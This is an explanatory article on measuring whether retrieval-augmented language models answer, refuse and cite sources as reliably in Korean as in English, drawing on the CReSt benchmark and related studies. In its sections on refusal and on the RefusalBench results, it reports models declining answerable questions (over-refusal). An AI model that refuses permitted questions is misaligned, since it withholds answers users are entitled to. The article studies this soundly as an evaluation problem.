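# Retrieval-augmented language models in Korean and English: are answers, refusals and citations equally reliable?

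## What would it mean for a model to be as reliable in Korean as in English?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that learns to write text from a very large body of existing text. A search step first picks out the pieces of a document collection, called passages, that are most likely to help, and the model then writes its answer from them. Companies and public bodies use RAG because their documents can be newer, more local or more private than anything in the model's training text, and because readers can check the answer against the documents.

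Most early research on RAG used English questions and documents, so it doesn't show whether the same models deserve as much trust from someone who asks in Korean about Korean documents. The answer depends on what "reliable" means.

### One question and ten passages

Suppose someone asks, "I am a Korean citizen and have just moved. Within how many days must I file a move-in report, and what is the fine for filing late?" In Korean, the question could be "저는 한국 국민이고 최근에 이사했습니다. 전입신고는 며칠 안에 해야 하고, 늦으면 과태료가 얼마인가요?"

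The search step usually has two stages. A retriever turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related meanings, and fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A slower program, the reranker, then processes the question together with each fetched passage and keeps the best ones. In *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*, which describes both stages in detail, Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024) fetched 50 passages per question and kept five.

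The model receives the question, the passages and a set of instructions. In *CReSt*, a Korean–English test of RAG, Khang, Park and colleagues (2025) gave each model ten passages and told it to use only what the passages explicitly state, to cite them by number, and to reply with a fixed sentence if they do not contain the answer. For the question about moving, nine of the ten passages might come from South Korea's *Resident Registration Act* (2016) and one from Hanam City's *Reporting Changes of Address (Foreign Residents)*.

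| Passage | Origin | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Article 6 | The register covers people who intend to live in a district for at least 30 days, but not foreigners |
| 2 | Article 10 | Details a resident must report, such as name and address |
| 3 | Article 16 | Move-in report due within 14 days of the move |
| 4 | Hanam City | Foreigners have 15 days to report a move; overseas Koreans with a resident card have 14 |
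| 5 | Article 17 | A move-in report also counts as a change of address for health insurance and military service |
| 6 | Article 21 | 30 days to object to an official change in the register |
| 7 | Article 40, late reports | Fine of up to 50,000 won |
| 8 | Article 40, reports still missing after an official notice | Fine of up to 100,000 won |
| 9 | Article 23 | Registration at the new address counts from the day of the report |
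| 10 | Article 24 | Identity cards for residents aged 17 and over |

A good answer briefly states that the filing deadline is 14 days (passage 3) and that the penalty for filing late without good cause is up to 50,000 won (passage 7). The Asia Business Daily's *What If the Existing Tenant Does Not Move Out After Lease Expiration?* gave the same two figures in December 2022.

### Grounding, refusal, over-refusal and citation

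Grounding is the degree to which the supplied passages support the answer. A true statement can be ungrounded. If the model adds that the mover may file by electronic document, it is right, because Article 34 of the Act allows this, but Article 34 is not among the ten passages, so the reader has nothing to check the statement against. Answering "15 days" would be a worse failure, because the number appears in passage 4 but applies to foreigners, and the question came from a citizen.

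Suppose passages 3 and 7 are replaced with two other articles of the Act, one about which local governments keep the fines and one allowing oral reports. The passages no longer give the citizen's deadline or the fine for lateness, and the model should tell the user so. This is a refusal, which means declining to answer because the passages do not contain the answer. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if the model explicitly states that it cannot answer from the context or that its knowledge is limited. A model that fails to refuse might reply "15 days, and up to 100,000 won", combining figures from passages 4 and 8. A hurried reader who looks up both figures will find them in the documents and may not notice the error.

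Removing only passage 7 leaves half of the question answerable, so a sensible reply gives the 14 days and declines to answer the rest. CReSt's annotators had two labels, answerable and unanswerable, and neither quite fits this case.

A model could avoid every unsupported answer by refusing everything, so a test also has to count over-refusal, which is declining to answer when the passages do contain the answer. For example, with all ten passages back in place, the model might reply that the documents do not settle the deadline, perhaps because both 14 days and 15 days appear in them. A model can make one of these errors far more often than the other. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered English questions and passages so that some no longer had a reliable answer. On its single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused,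 but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

Citation means naming the passages that support the answer. A model may get both figures right and cite passages 4 and 7. Passage 4 does contain "14 days", but for overseas Koreans, so a citizen who follows the reference lands on a rule for somebody else. Khang and colleagues score citations with two fractions. If *P* is the set of passages the model cites and *G* the set that human annotators marked as evidence, then

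- precision = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*|, the share of the cited passages that are real evidence;
- recall = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, the share of the real evidence that the model cites.

Here *G* contains passages 3 and 7. Citing passages 4 and 7 gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/2. Citing all ten passages gives a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2/10, so a test needs both measures.

### Refusal of harmful requests is a different thing

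Suppose the same citizen asks how to register at an address where they do not live, to get a child into a better school. Even if the passages cover everything about the filing, a model might decline because Article 37 of the Act makes a false report a crime. This is refusal of a harmful request, in which the model declines because an answer could cause harm. Muhamed and colleagues call it "compliance refusal" and distinguish it from "selective refusal", which is a response to flawed or missing evidence. A model that is strict about one may not be equally strict about the other, so results on harmful requests do not show how a model handles missing evidence.

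In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a joint test by government AI institutes, including South Korea's, of how Mistral Large and Gemma 2 handled harmful requests in ten languages. They report that refusals in Korean, Japanese, French and Farsi avoided direct rejection, which speakers would find impolite. If Korean refusals for lack of evidence are just as indirect, a marking program that searches for a flat "I cannot answer" will miss some of them.

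### Four places where language enters

In a RAG system, the question, the passages, the instructions and the answer can each be in Korean or English. The English version of the moving example changes all four at once, but real users often mix the two languages. A foreign spouse may ask in English about Korean statutes. Staff in Seoul may ask in Korean about an English manual, under instructions that an engineer wrote in English. There are sixteen possible combinations, and "the same task in Korean" could describe any of the fifteen that include Korean.

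The language of the retrieved passages and the instruction can greatly affect how often a model replies in Korean. Chirkova and colleagues gave Korean questions to Command-R-35B, a multilingual model from 2024, with a short English instruction that did not mention the language of the answer. The model replied in Korean 54.3% of the time with passages from English Wikipedia and 99.9% of the time with passages from Korean Wikipedia. When the passages were in English but the instruction was in Korean and explicitly asked for a Korean answer, the figure was 100%. These percentages exclude very short replies, whose language is hard for a program to identify, and they measure only the language of the replies, not their correctness.

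Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes a model whose developers found that English reasoning gave better results than Korean reasoning, even on Korean prompts. They therefore trained it to reason in English and give the final answer in the user's language. Even when the prompt and answer are both in Korean, the user may be relying on the model's reasoning in English.

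### What kind of language Korean is for a model

Models learn mostly from web text, and English dominates the web. Common Crawl, which publishes large copies of the web, acknowledged in December 2024 that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Wikipedia gives a rough idea of the gap. When Chirkova and colleagues split it into 100-word passages, they got 25 million in English and 1.6 million in Korean. These counts slightly understate the amount of Korean text, because each space-separated word in Korean holds more information than one in English.

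That packing comes from Korean grammar. South Korea's AI safety institute, in its part of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), describes Korean as agglutinative, meaning that it builds words by joining small units of meaning end to end. It also places the verb last and marks politeness through a complex system of honorifics. Particles attach directly to nouns, so the term for a move-in report, 전입신고, becomes 전입신고는 when it is the topic of a sentence and 전입신고를 when it is the object. In the bilingual list of the Act's articles from the Ministry of the Interior and Safety (2020), "Change of Domicile" is 거주지의 이동, where 의 means "of" and is attached to the word for domicile. Korean also has its own script, Hangul, which groups letters into syllable blocks and shares no characters with the English alphabet. Both the script and the particles affect how a model splits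 text into units.

Khang and colleagues call Korean "a comparatively low-resource language", meaning that it has less text and other training data than English. That is true of almost every language, and there is far more Korean text online than Swahili or Yoruba. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a training dataset, classes only 155 of its 2,282 languages as high- or medium-resource. The kinds of failure also differ. Vij and colleagues found invented or meaningless text more often in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, which they class as lower-resourced. In Korean, the more likely problem is a fluent answer that is wrong about its evidence, which is harder for a reader to spot than gibberish.

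### Three claims that "matches English" can make

Someone who says a model is as reliable in Korean as in English may mean any of three easily confused things about its results in the two languages: the average scores are equal, each kind of error is equally common, or the same question has the same outcome.

Suppose a test has 20 questions, each asked in both languages. The passages answer ten of them but not the other ten. A model earns a point for each correct answer and each proper refusal. For simplicity, its only mistake on an answerable question is to refuse it.

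| | Model A, English | Model A, Korean | Model B, English | Model B, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 9 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Answerable: refused | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Unanswerable: refused | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Points out of 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Model A has the same average in both languages but behaves quite differently. In English it gives an unsupported answer to half of the questions it should refuse. In Korean it does so for only a fifth of them, but it also refuses four out of ten answerable questions. A housing office that worries about quoting the wrong fine would prefer the Korean behaviour, while a busy help desk might prefer the English. OpenAI's o4-mini is a real example. In CReSt, it scored 0.439 in English and 0.446 in Korean, with a different mix of errors in each language.

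Model B also has equal error rates, but suppose it fails on questions 1, 2 and 11 to 14 in English and on questions 3, 4 and 15 to 18 in Korean. It then succeeds in one language and fails in the other on 12 of the 20 questions. If question 3 is the one about moving, the English speaker in a household learns about the 14 days while the Korean speaker gets a refusal. Vij and colleagues found this pattern with harmful requests in Cantonese. The two models gave unacceptable responses about as often in Cantonese as in English, but to different prompts, and most of the mismatches came from real differences in what the models wrote.

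If a model gets the same outcome on every question in Korean and English, its error rates in the two languages are equal, and equal error rates guarantee equal averages. But equal averages don't guarantee equal error rates, and equal error rates don't guarantee the same outcome on each question. Expecting identical outcomes is unreasonable for any model, because asking the same English question twice does not always produce the same reply. A fairer standard is that outcomes differ between Korean and English no more often than they do between two English runs.

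## How can a test separate the effect of language from differences in material and marking?

Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right in English and 68 in Korean. The model may be worse at Korean, the Korean questions may be harder, or the marking program may reject Korean answers that a person would accept. Test builders use four main designs to tell these explanations apart, but each design cannot rule out a different one.

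| Design | What stays the same | What could still pass for an effect of language |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel test: the same items, translated | Facts, documents, wrong passages | Translation errors, unnatural wording |
| Comparable test: one procedure, native documents in each language | The way of building items | Harder documents or more tempting wrong passages in one language |
| Single-document swap: one passage changes language | Question, instructions, all other passages | A badly translated passage, or one that stands out from the rest |
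| Crossed design: each language with each country's material | The material, when comparing languages | Translation errors, and "matching" items that are not equally hard |

### Translated questions and native ones

In a parallel test, the Korean and English versions contain the same traps. The English version of the question about moving house would still come with one passage that gives 14 days and another that gives 15. But inconsistent translation can make the English version harder. If the translator writes "move-in report" in the question and "notice of transfer" in the passage that answers it, an English reader has to guess that these are the same thing. The model's English score then drops, which makes the model look better at Korean than it is. Translation can also make a text easier. Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues note in *MEMERAG* (2025) that translated text tends to have simpler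 syntax and vocabulary than native text.

The language in which the questions were first written also matters. Chirkova and colleagues used MKQA, a set of English questions translated into 25 languages, and XOR-TyDi QA, whose Korean questions come from Korean speakers. On MKQA, Command-R-35B scored 70.2 in English and 32.2 in Korean, a gap of 38 points, using English Wikipedia for both. On the native Korean questions, it scored 40.8 with Korean Wikipedia, 23 points below its 64.2 on a companion set of native English questions. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but a Korean score on translated questions partly measures how well the system answers questions that English speakers ask.

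The search step can also add to the gap between Korean and English. For the MKQA questions, Chirkova and colleagues report that the retriever found the right English passages 88.5% of the time for English questions and 61.5% for Korean ones. When they gave the model the right passages directly, its Korean score rose from 33.9 to 44.1, while its English score rose only from 70.2 to 71.2. The search therefore accounted for about nine points of the original 36-point gap. A test of the model alone should use passages chosen in advance.

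A comparable test, such as CReSt, uses the same procedure in each language but starts from documents originally written in that language instead of translations. The text is natural in both languages but may not be equally hard. MEMERAG is another example, though it covers English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi, not Korean. Cruz Blandón and colleagues took questions from native speakers, had models answer them from passages, and paid native annotators to mark whether the passages supported each sentence of the answers. They then tested how well other models could do the same marking. GPT-4o mini scored 68.4% in English and 74.1% in Hindi, compared with 50% for guessing.

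The English half of the test was probably harder than the Hindi half, because checking an inference is harder than recognising a paraphrase. In English, 41.2% of the sentences were logical conclusions from the passages and 8.5% were direct paraphrases. In Hindi, 5.7% were logical conclusions and 40.7% were direct paraphrases. GPT-4o mini's better result in Hindi therefore doesn't show that it reads Hindi better than English.

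In tests of refusal, the wrong passages may also be more misleading in one language than in the other. If a question is about moving house, a model can easily reject ten passages about pensions, but a passage that gives a 15-day deadline for foreigners is much harder to reject. If the Korean half of a test has more of these misleading passages, the model will more often fail to refuse in Korean, even if it handles both languages equally well. In *NoMIRACL*, a multilingual test of refusal, the wrong passages are easier to reject in some languages than in others.

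### Changing one document, or the country

A single-document swap keeps the question, the instructions and nine of the ten passages in English, and shows the remaining passage once in English and once in Korean. Ki and colleagues used this design to study citation. If the model cites the passage less often in Korean, something about that passage must be the cause. However, the Korean passage is also the only one in a different language, and a model might neglect any passage that stands out. Putting one English passage among nine Korean ones would help check this. Neither version measures how the model handles a question with only Korean passages, which is the normal case for a housing office in Seoul.

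A Korean test usually changes the country along with the language. The crossed design separates the two by asking about Korean material in both languages and about, say, American material in both languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* crosses language and country in this way. Suppose a model scores 80% on Korean law in Korean and 70% in English, but 75% on American law in Korean and 85% in English. Its average is 77.5% in both languages, which hides a ten-point advantage for the local language in each country. A test that covered only one country's law would favour that country's language.

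Matching items for the two countries can be hard to find. The United States has no national resident register, so the counterpart of a Korean move-in report might be a change of address on a driving licence. The licence rule could be simpler than the Korean one, or better covered in the model's training data. Such differences affect any comparison between countries, but not the comparison between languages within one country.

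### A translation check on Korean exam questions

Translating questions into English can lower a model's score. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,466 questions with images from Korean civil-service, technical and other exams. For 200 questions that depend on Korean laws, institutions, history or official terms, it translated the question and answer options into English and left the images unchanged. GPT-5 fell from 42.5% correct in Korean to 29.0% in English, and Gemini 3 Flash from 58.0% to 40.0%.

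Lee and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with these questions because they lack local knowledge, not because they have trouble processing Korean. The Korean wording clearly helped, plausibly because an official Korean term is a better cue to what the model knows about Korean law than an English paraphrase. But poor translation could produce the same drop in English, as could the mismatch between an English question and an image containing Korean text. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate language from local knowledge, visual complexity and subject difficulty.

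Both models did better in Korean than in English, and the way the questions were selected does not explain this. Every question that any of four other models answered correctly in Korean had already been removed, which should make the remaining questions look harder in Korean than in English.

KMMMU also has a comparison that keeps the language constant. With all questions in Korean, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct answered 27.1% of the Korea-specific questions correctly and 40.6% of the others. Because the two groups cover different subjects, Lee and colleagues calculated the gap within each subject and averaged the gaps, weighting each subject by its share of the whole benchmark. The average gap was still 13.4 points, with a gap of 46.2 points in business and public administration and only 0.3 in engineering. Someone who compared the Korea-specific score with a score on a general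 English exam could easily blame the Korean language for a gap that appears even when all the questions are in Korean.

The models answered these exam questions without retrieved passages, so they had to remember the rules. In RAG, the passages supply the rules, and the Korean wording may therefore help less. It could still matter when a translated question uses a different term from the document.

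### Comparing the same question in both languages

Because a parallel test asks each question twice, every question has one of four outcomes. Here are the counts from KMMMU's translation check.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 52 | 78 |
| Right only in Korean | 33 | 38 |
| Right only in English | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong in both languages | 109 | 82 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two languages disagree. If language made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to favour Korean or English, like a coin toss. Let *n* be the number of disagreements and *m* the smaller of the two counts. The probability of a split at least this uneven, called the p-value, is

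*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. (If the formula gives more than 1, *p* is 1.)

The model with 75 right answers in English and 68 in Korean might have eight questions right only in English and one right only in Korean. Then *n* = 9 and *m* = 1, so *p* = 2 × (1 + 9) / 512 = 0.039, and chance would rarely produce such a split. If instead 20 questions were right only in English and 13 only in Korean, the scores would still be 75 and 68, but *p* would be 0.30, so chance could easily explain the difference. For GPT-5 in KMMMU, *n* = 39 and *m* = 6, so *p* is about 0.000014. For Gemini 3 Flash, *p* is about 0.0000000015.

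A comparable test has no paired questions, so McNemar's test does not apply. Scores of 75 and 68 on two different sets of 100 questions give a *p* of about 0.27, and distinguishing a gap of that size from chance would take many more questions.

McNemar's test also cannot show that a model gives the same outcome in both languages. Model B, the invented model with equal error rates but failures on different questions, was right on six questions only in Korean and on six others only in English. The test gives a *p* of 1, although the outcome changed on 12 of the 20 questions. Whether 12 is a lot depends on how many outcomes change between two English runs.

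### Separating discrimination from the refusal threshold

A model may refuse more often in Korean because it is worse at telling which questions the passages answer, or because it needs less reason to refuse. Counting right and wrong outcomes is not enough to separate these causes, but signal detection theory has a measure for each.

Both measures start from refusal accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and the over-refusal rate, the share of answerable questions that it refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84.1%) = 1 and *z*(15.9%) = −1. Then

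- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(refusal accuracy) − *z*(over-refusal rate);
- refusal threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(refusal accuracy) + *z*(over-refusal rate)].

A higher *d′* means the model separates the two kinds of question better. A higher *c* means it refuses less often, whether or not it should refuse. Here is an invented model with the same *d′* in both languages.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
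| Refusal accuracy | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Over-refusal rate | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| *z*(refusal accuracy) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| *z*(over-refusal rate) | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| *d′* | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| *c* | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The model distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions equally well in both languages, but it refuses more readily in Korean. A test with only unanswerable questions would therefore put Korean nine points ahead, and a test with only answerable ones would put it 15 points behind. A developer might fix this by changing the Korean instructions. If *d′*, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of question, were lower in Korean, making the model more or less willing to refuse would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

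Model A, the invented model with equal averages but different errors, differs between the two languages mostly in its threshold for refusing. It refused five of ten unanswerable questions and one of ten answerable ones in English, and eight and four in Korean. Its *d′* is 1.28 in English and 1.09 in Korean, a negligible difference with so few questions. Its *c* is 0.64 in English and −0.29 in Korean.

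The formulas assume that the two kinds of question form bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of a given model. They also fail when a share is 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of questions. *d′* also depends on the material. If the wrong passages are easier to dismiss in English, *d′* will be higher in English even for a model that reads both languages equally well.

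### Marking short answers and refusals

Marking can go wrong even when the material is perfectly matched. The simplest marking program searches the reply for the words of a stored answer. It finds "14 days" in the English reply "It is 14 days", but it misses 14일 in the Korean equivalent, 14일입니다, because that reply is written as a single word.

Foreign names cause similar trouble because they often have more than one spelling. Chirkova and colleagues therefore split each word of the stored answer into overlapping three-character sequences and calculated the share that appear in the reply, a measure they call character 3-gram recall. Their example is the name "Sofya Kovalevskaya". "Sofya" gives *sof*, *ofy* and *fya*, and "Kovalevskaya" gives ten more. If the model writes "Sofia Kovalevskaia", neither word matches, but 9 of the 13 sequences do, for a score of 69.2%.

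This helps less in Korean, because each Hangul character is a whole syllable. The stored answer 소피야 코발렙스카야, for example, has only five three-character sequences. A model that writes 소피아 코발레프스카야, another common spelling of the same name, matches only one of them (스카야) and scores 20%. In the two question sets that Chirkova and colleagues used, the median stored answer is even shorter in Korean, at five or six characters, compared with 11 to 13 in English. A two-syllable answer such as 서울 (Seoul) has no three-character sequences. A score of 40 in Korean is therefore not equivalent to a score of 40 in English. Splitting Hangul characters into their letters before comparing answers would reduce the difference.

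The measure also ignores anything extra in the reply, so "14일 또는 15일" ("14 or 15 days") gets full marks even though it doesn't tell somebody with a deadline which number is right.

Chirkova and colleagues checked 50 MKQA answers by hand in each of three languages. Of the Russian answers, five were correct but gave names in English, and six were correct but spelled names differently from the stored answer. The corresponding counts were six and two for Chinese, and both were zero for French. They did not check Korean answers, but Korean shares the underlying problem of writing foreign names in a different script.

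A program can also miss refusals. If it looks for one fixed English sentence, it will not count 제공된 문서에는 답이 없습니다 ("the documents provided do not contain the answer"). If a model refuses 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones in both languages, but the program misses a quarter of its Korean refusals, the recorded Korean rates are 60% and 15%. The model's *d′* then appears to fall from 1.68 in English to 1.29 in Korean, and its *c* to rise from 0 to 0.39. This makes the model seem less able to recognise missing evidence in Korean and less willing to refuse, although it behaves the same in both languages. The tester can avoid this by asking the model to fill in a separate yes-or-no field for whether the passages contain the answer.

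### How well do model judges mark Korean?

Matching characters does not work for long answers, so many researchers use a model judge, which is a language model that marks other models' answers. If the judge is worse at Korean than at English, its marking mistakes will look like mistakes by the model it marks.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) compared models' scoring of Korean answers with people's, using a dataset called KUDGE. They wrote 90 questions in Korean, mostly about Korean culture, and collected answers from 31 models. Fifteen people scored the answers from 1 to 5, with two people for each answer. GPT-4o's score was within half a point of the human average for 61.3% of the answers, where guessing would give 30.9%. When choosing between a good and a bad answer, it agreed with people 87.8% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 56.5% and 89.1% on the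 same two measures.

These results do not show whether the judges would do better in English. KUDGE tests this in a separate part that has Korean and English versions. The judge sees a correct and an incorrect solution to the same exam question and has to pick the correct one. The English solutions are translations of the Korean originals.

| Judge | Easier questions, Korean | Easier questions, English | Harder questions, Korean | Harder questions, English |
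|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.9% | 83.1% | 53.5% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.8% | 71.8% | 63.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 71.7% | 78.9% | 30.3% | 41.4% |
| Mistral Large | 74.1% | 79.3% | 46.5% | 53.5% |

All four models were more accurate in English on the easier questions, by 3 to 12 points. On the 99 harder questions, Llama 3.1 70B was 15 points more accurate in Korean, and the other three were more accurate in English. Several scores on the harder questions are close to or below the 50% that guessing would give, so they are weak evidence about the effect of language. A judge that is 12 points less accurate in Korean could create a gap between the languages where none exists.

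The kind of error a judge makes matters at least as much as its overall error rate. Son and colleagues also planted false information in 54 good Korean answers from KUDGE and asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark them. Each judge noticed only nine of the errors. When only individual words were changed, GPT-4o caught one of 34 errors and Claude caught none. A wrong deadline or fine in a RAG answer is this kind of error. The judges found 26 and 32 of the errors when they saw the original answer next to the altered one, but a judge rarely has a correct version for comparison. The experiment had no English version, so it shows a weakness in Korean but not a gap between the languages.

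MEMERAG suggests that such errors are hard to catch in other languages too, even with the passages at hand. In French, GPT-4o mini recognised 93.4% of the direct paraphrases as supported but caught only 26.7% of the sentences that subtly changed a passage's meaning. Giving it the human annotators' guidelines raised its average across the five languages from 59.7% to 71.6%.

Judges can also overlook foreign words in a Korean answer. In *MM-EVAL*, a multilingual test of judges, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) paired normal answers with copies into which a model had inserted words from other languages. GPT-4o chose the normal answer in only 68.4% of the 187 Korean pairs, compared with 87.4% for an older version of GPT-4.

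All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. For *KoAGE* (2026), a test of newly coined Korean words, a Korean-language expert checked 150 judgments by Claude Opus 5 and agreed with 81.3% of them on a three-level scale. Agreement was 91% for single-word answers but 72% for definitions that depended on usage. This is respectable for difficult material, but it has no English counterpart either.

The language of the marking instructions may also affect the verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, gave seven models the same criteria for marking support dialogues, once in Korean and once in English. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between models from different companies was 0.687 with the Korean criteria and 0.745 with the English ones. Most disagreements involved criteria with a negation,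 a condition or an exception. An example would be "Count it as a refusal unless the reply also gives the deadline." Han and Kim had no human marks, so they could not tell which verdicts were right.

An LLM judge can give the same verdicts across languages and still be wrong, so agreement alone is weak evidence of quality. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. The most consistent, GPT-4o, reached a kappa of 0.54 at best. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge was less accurate on the set where it agreed more across languages. It had a kappa of 0.55 on a set of exam questions and was right 56% of the time, while on a set of story endings it had a kappa of 0.24 and was right 74% of the time.

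The remedy is to have people mark a sample of the answers in each language. Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time in both Korean and English. In English the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it reports a score of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. In Korean it accepts 85% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and reports 72%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the judge. If a human-marked sample reveals the judge's two acceptance rates, the tester can recover the true score:

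true score = (reported score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For Korean this is (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 80%, and for English (78 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 80%. The sample has to include Korean answers, because correcting the Korean score with the English acceptance rates would give 73%. Many researchers skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that most relied on a single judge and that researchers tended to trust its verdicts too much.

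## What did the main Korean–English benchmark find?

CReSt tests answers, refusals and citations together, in both Korean and English. Khang and colleagues at the South Korean AI company Upstage released it in May 2025 with results for ten models. Three of the ten scored slightly higher in Korean. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap in favor of English because it had far fewer recorded refusals in Korean. Its scores on answerable questions were higher in Korean.

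### How Upstage built the test

CReSt has 1,048 questions in English and 1,197 in Korean. It is a comparable test, meaning that the two halves use the same procedure but different documents. The English documents are PDF files from Common Crawl, and the Korean ones are document images the team collected from South Korea's National Assembly Library. The team drew 2,000 documents from each source and converted them to text with Upstage's own software, once with HTML tags that preserve the layout and once without. It then cut the text into passages of random length.

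OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions in four stages. The examples here are invented to show what the stages could produce from the rules on moving house.

| Stage | What GPT-4o writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Key facts | A label and its value | Deadline for a move-in report: 14 days |
| Basic question | A question that looks up one fact | Within how many days must a resident file a move-in report? |
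| Simple question | A question that needs one kind of reasoning | Someone moves on 3 March. What is the last day for the report? (17 March) |
| Complex question | A question that combines several kinds | Someone moves on 3 March and reports on 20 March. How many days late is that, and what is the maximum fine? (3 days; 50,000 won) |

Only the last two stages supply test questions, of which 743 are simple and 1,502 are complex. About three quarters of the questions include several conditions, 848 involve arithmetic, and 532 require the model to compare table entries.

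GPT-4o wrote each question from one to five passages of a single document. The team then added passages on similar topics until each question had ten. Together, the questions and passages are long. The files that Khang, Park and colleagues (2025) made public in *Dataset for CReSt* average about 53 kilobytes per question, or roughly 50,000 characters if the text is English.

Human annotators checked every question against all ten passages, without knowing which ones GPT-4o had used. They corrected the answer where necessary and marked the passages that supported it. If the passages lacked enough information, the annotators either changed the question slightly to make it answerable or labelled it unanswerable. This left 1,232 answerable questions and 1,013 unanswerable ones.

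The unanswerable questions are therefore mostly questions that GPT-4o generated as answerable but that people found had no answer. The passages supplied with them usually come from the right document and cover the right subject, but don't quite answer the question. This helps explain why, in the main results, no model refused as many as 40% of the unanswerable questions in either language.

Both halves use the same English instructions, which include the exact sentence a model must use to refuse: "I cannot answer because the question is unanswerable with the documents." Only the questions and passages in the Korean half are in Korean, so a model writing in Korean has to switch to English to refuse.

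### How the scoring works

GPT-4o compares each answer with the stored answer and labels it correct, partially correct or wrong. A simple program looks for the refusal sentence.

| Question | Model's response | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct | 1 |
| Answerable | Partially correct | 0.5 |
| Answerable | Wrong | 0 |
| Answerable | Refusal | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Refusal | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

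The Unified Score is the mean of two averages, one over the answerable questions and one over the unanswerable ones. Both averages count equally, so the score does not depend on the share of unanswerable questions, which is 50% in English and 41% in Korean.

A model that refuses every question scores −1 on the answerable questions and 1 on the unanswerable ones, for a Unified Score of 0. A model that never refuses does much better, because its Unified Score is half its score on the answerable questions. OpenAI's o3-mini refused only 4.2% of the unanswerable English questions and still had the second-highest English score. A good Unified Score is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses when it should.

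### Llama's gap is a refusal gap

The ten models were Llama-3.3-70B, five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o4-mini. The newest two, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025. Results for eight of the ten models follow.

| Model | Unified Score, English | Unified Score, Korean | Refusal accuracy, English | Refusal accuracy, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.248 | 0.204 | 28.2% | 9.6% |
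| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.365 | 0.331 | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.307 | 0.300 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 | 0.260 | 31.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.384 | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.368 | 0.383 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.387 | 0.375 | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| o4-mini | 0.439 | 0.446 | 20.9% | 23.0% |

Khang and colleagues single out Llama's drop in Unified Score, from 0.325 in English to 0.260 in Korean, as a considerable gap. The published figures show that the loss comes entirely from questions Llama should have refused. Its average mark on these unanswerable questions fell from 0.312 in English to 0.069 in Korean, while its average on the answerable ones rose from 0.338 to 0.450. Someone who read only the Unified Score might wrongly conclude that Llama understands Korean documents badly.

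GPT-4o shows no such change. Its refusal accuracy is 33% in both languages, and its Unified Scores differ by less than 0.01.

### Working out the over-refusal rate

Determining whether Llama's discrimination or its refusal threshold changed in Korean also requires the over-refusal rate. Khang and colleagues do not report this rate, but it can be calculated from what they do report.

We can work out how many questions were answerable and unanswerable in each language from the models' refusal accuracies. Llama's refusal accuracy in English is 31.23%, which is 163 out of 522. The other nine models' English refusal accuracies also correspond to whole numbers out of 522, so the English half must have 522 unanswerable questions and 526 answerable ones. The same reasoning gives 491 unanswerable and 706 answerable questions in Korean. These counts add up to the published totals of 1,013 unanswerable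 and 1,232 answerable questions.

Let *C* and *P* be the shares of answerable questions with correct and partially correct answers, *R* the refusal accuracy, *U* the Unified Score and *f* the over-refusal rate. Under the marking scheme,

*U* = ½ [(*C* + *P*/2 − *f*) + *R*]

and therefore

*f* = *C* + *P*/2 + *R* − 2*U*.

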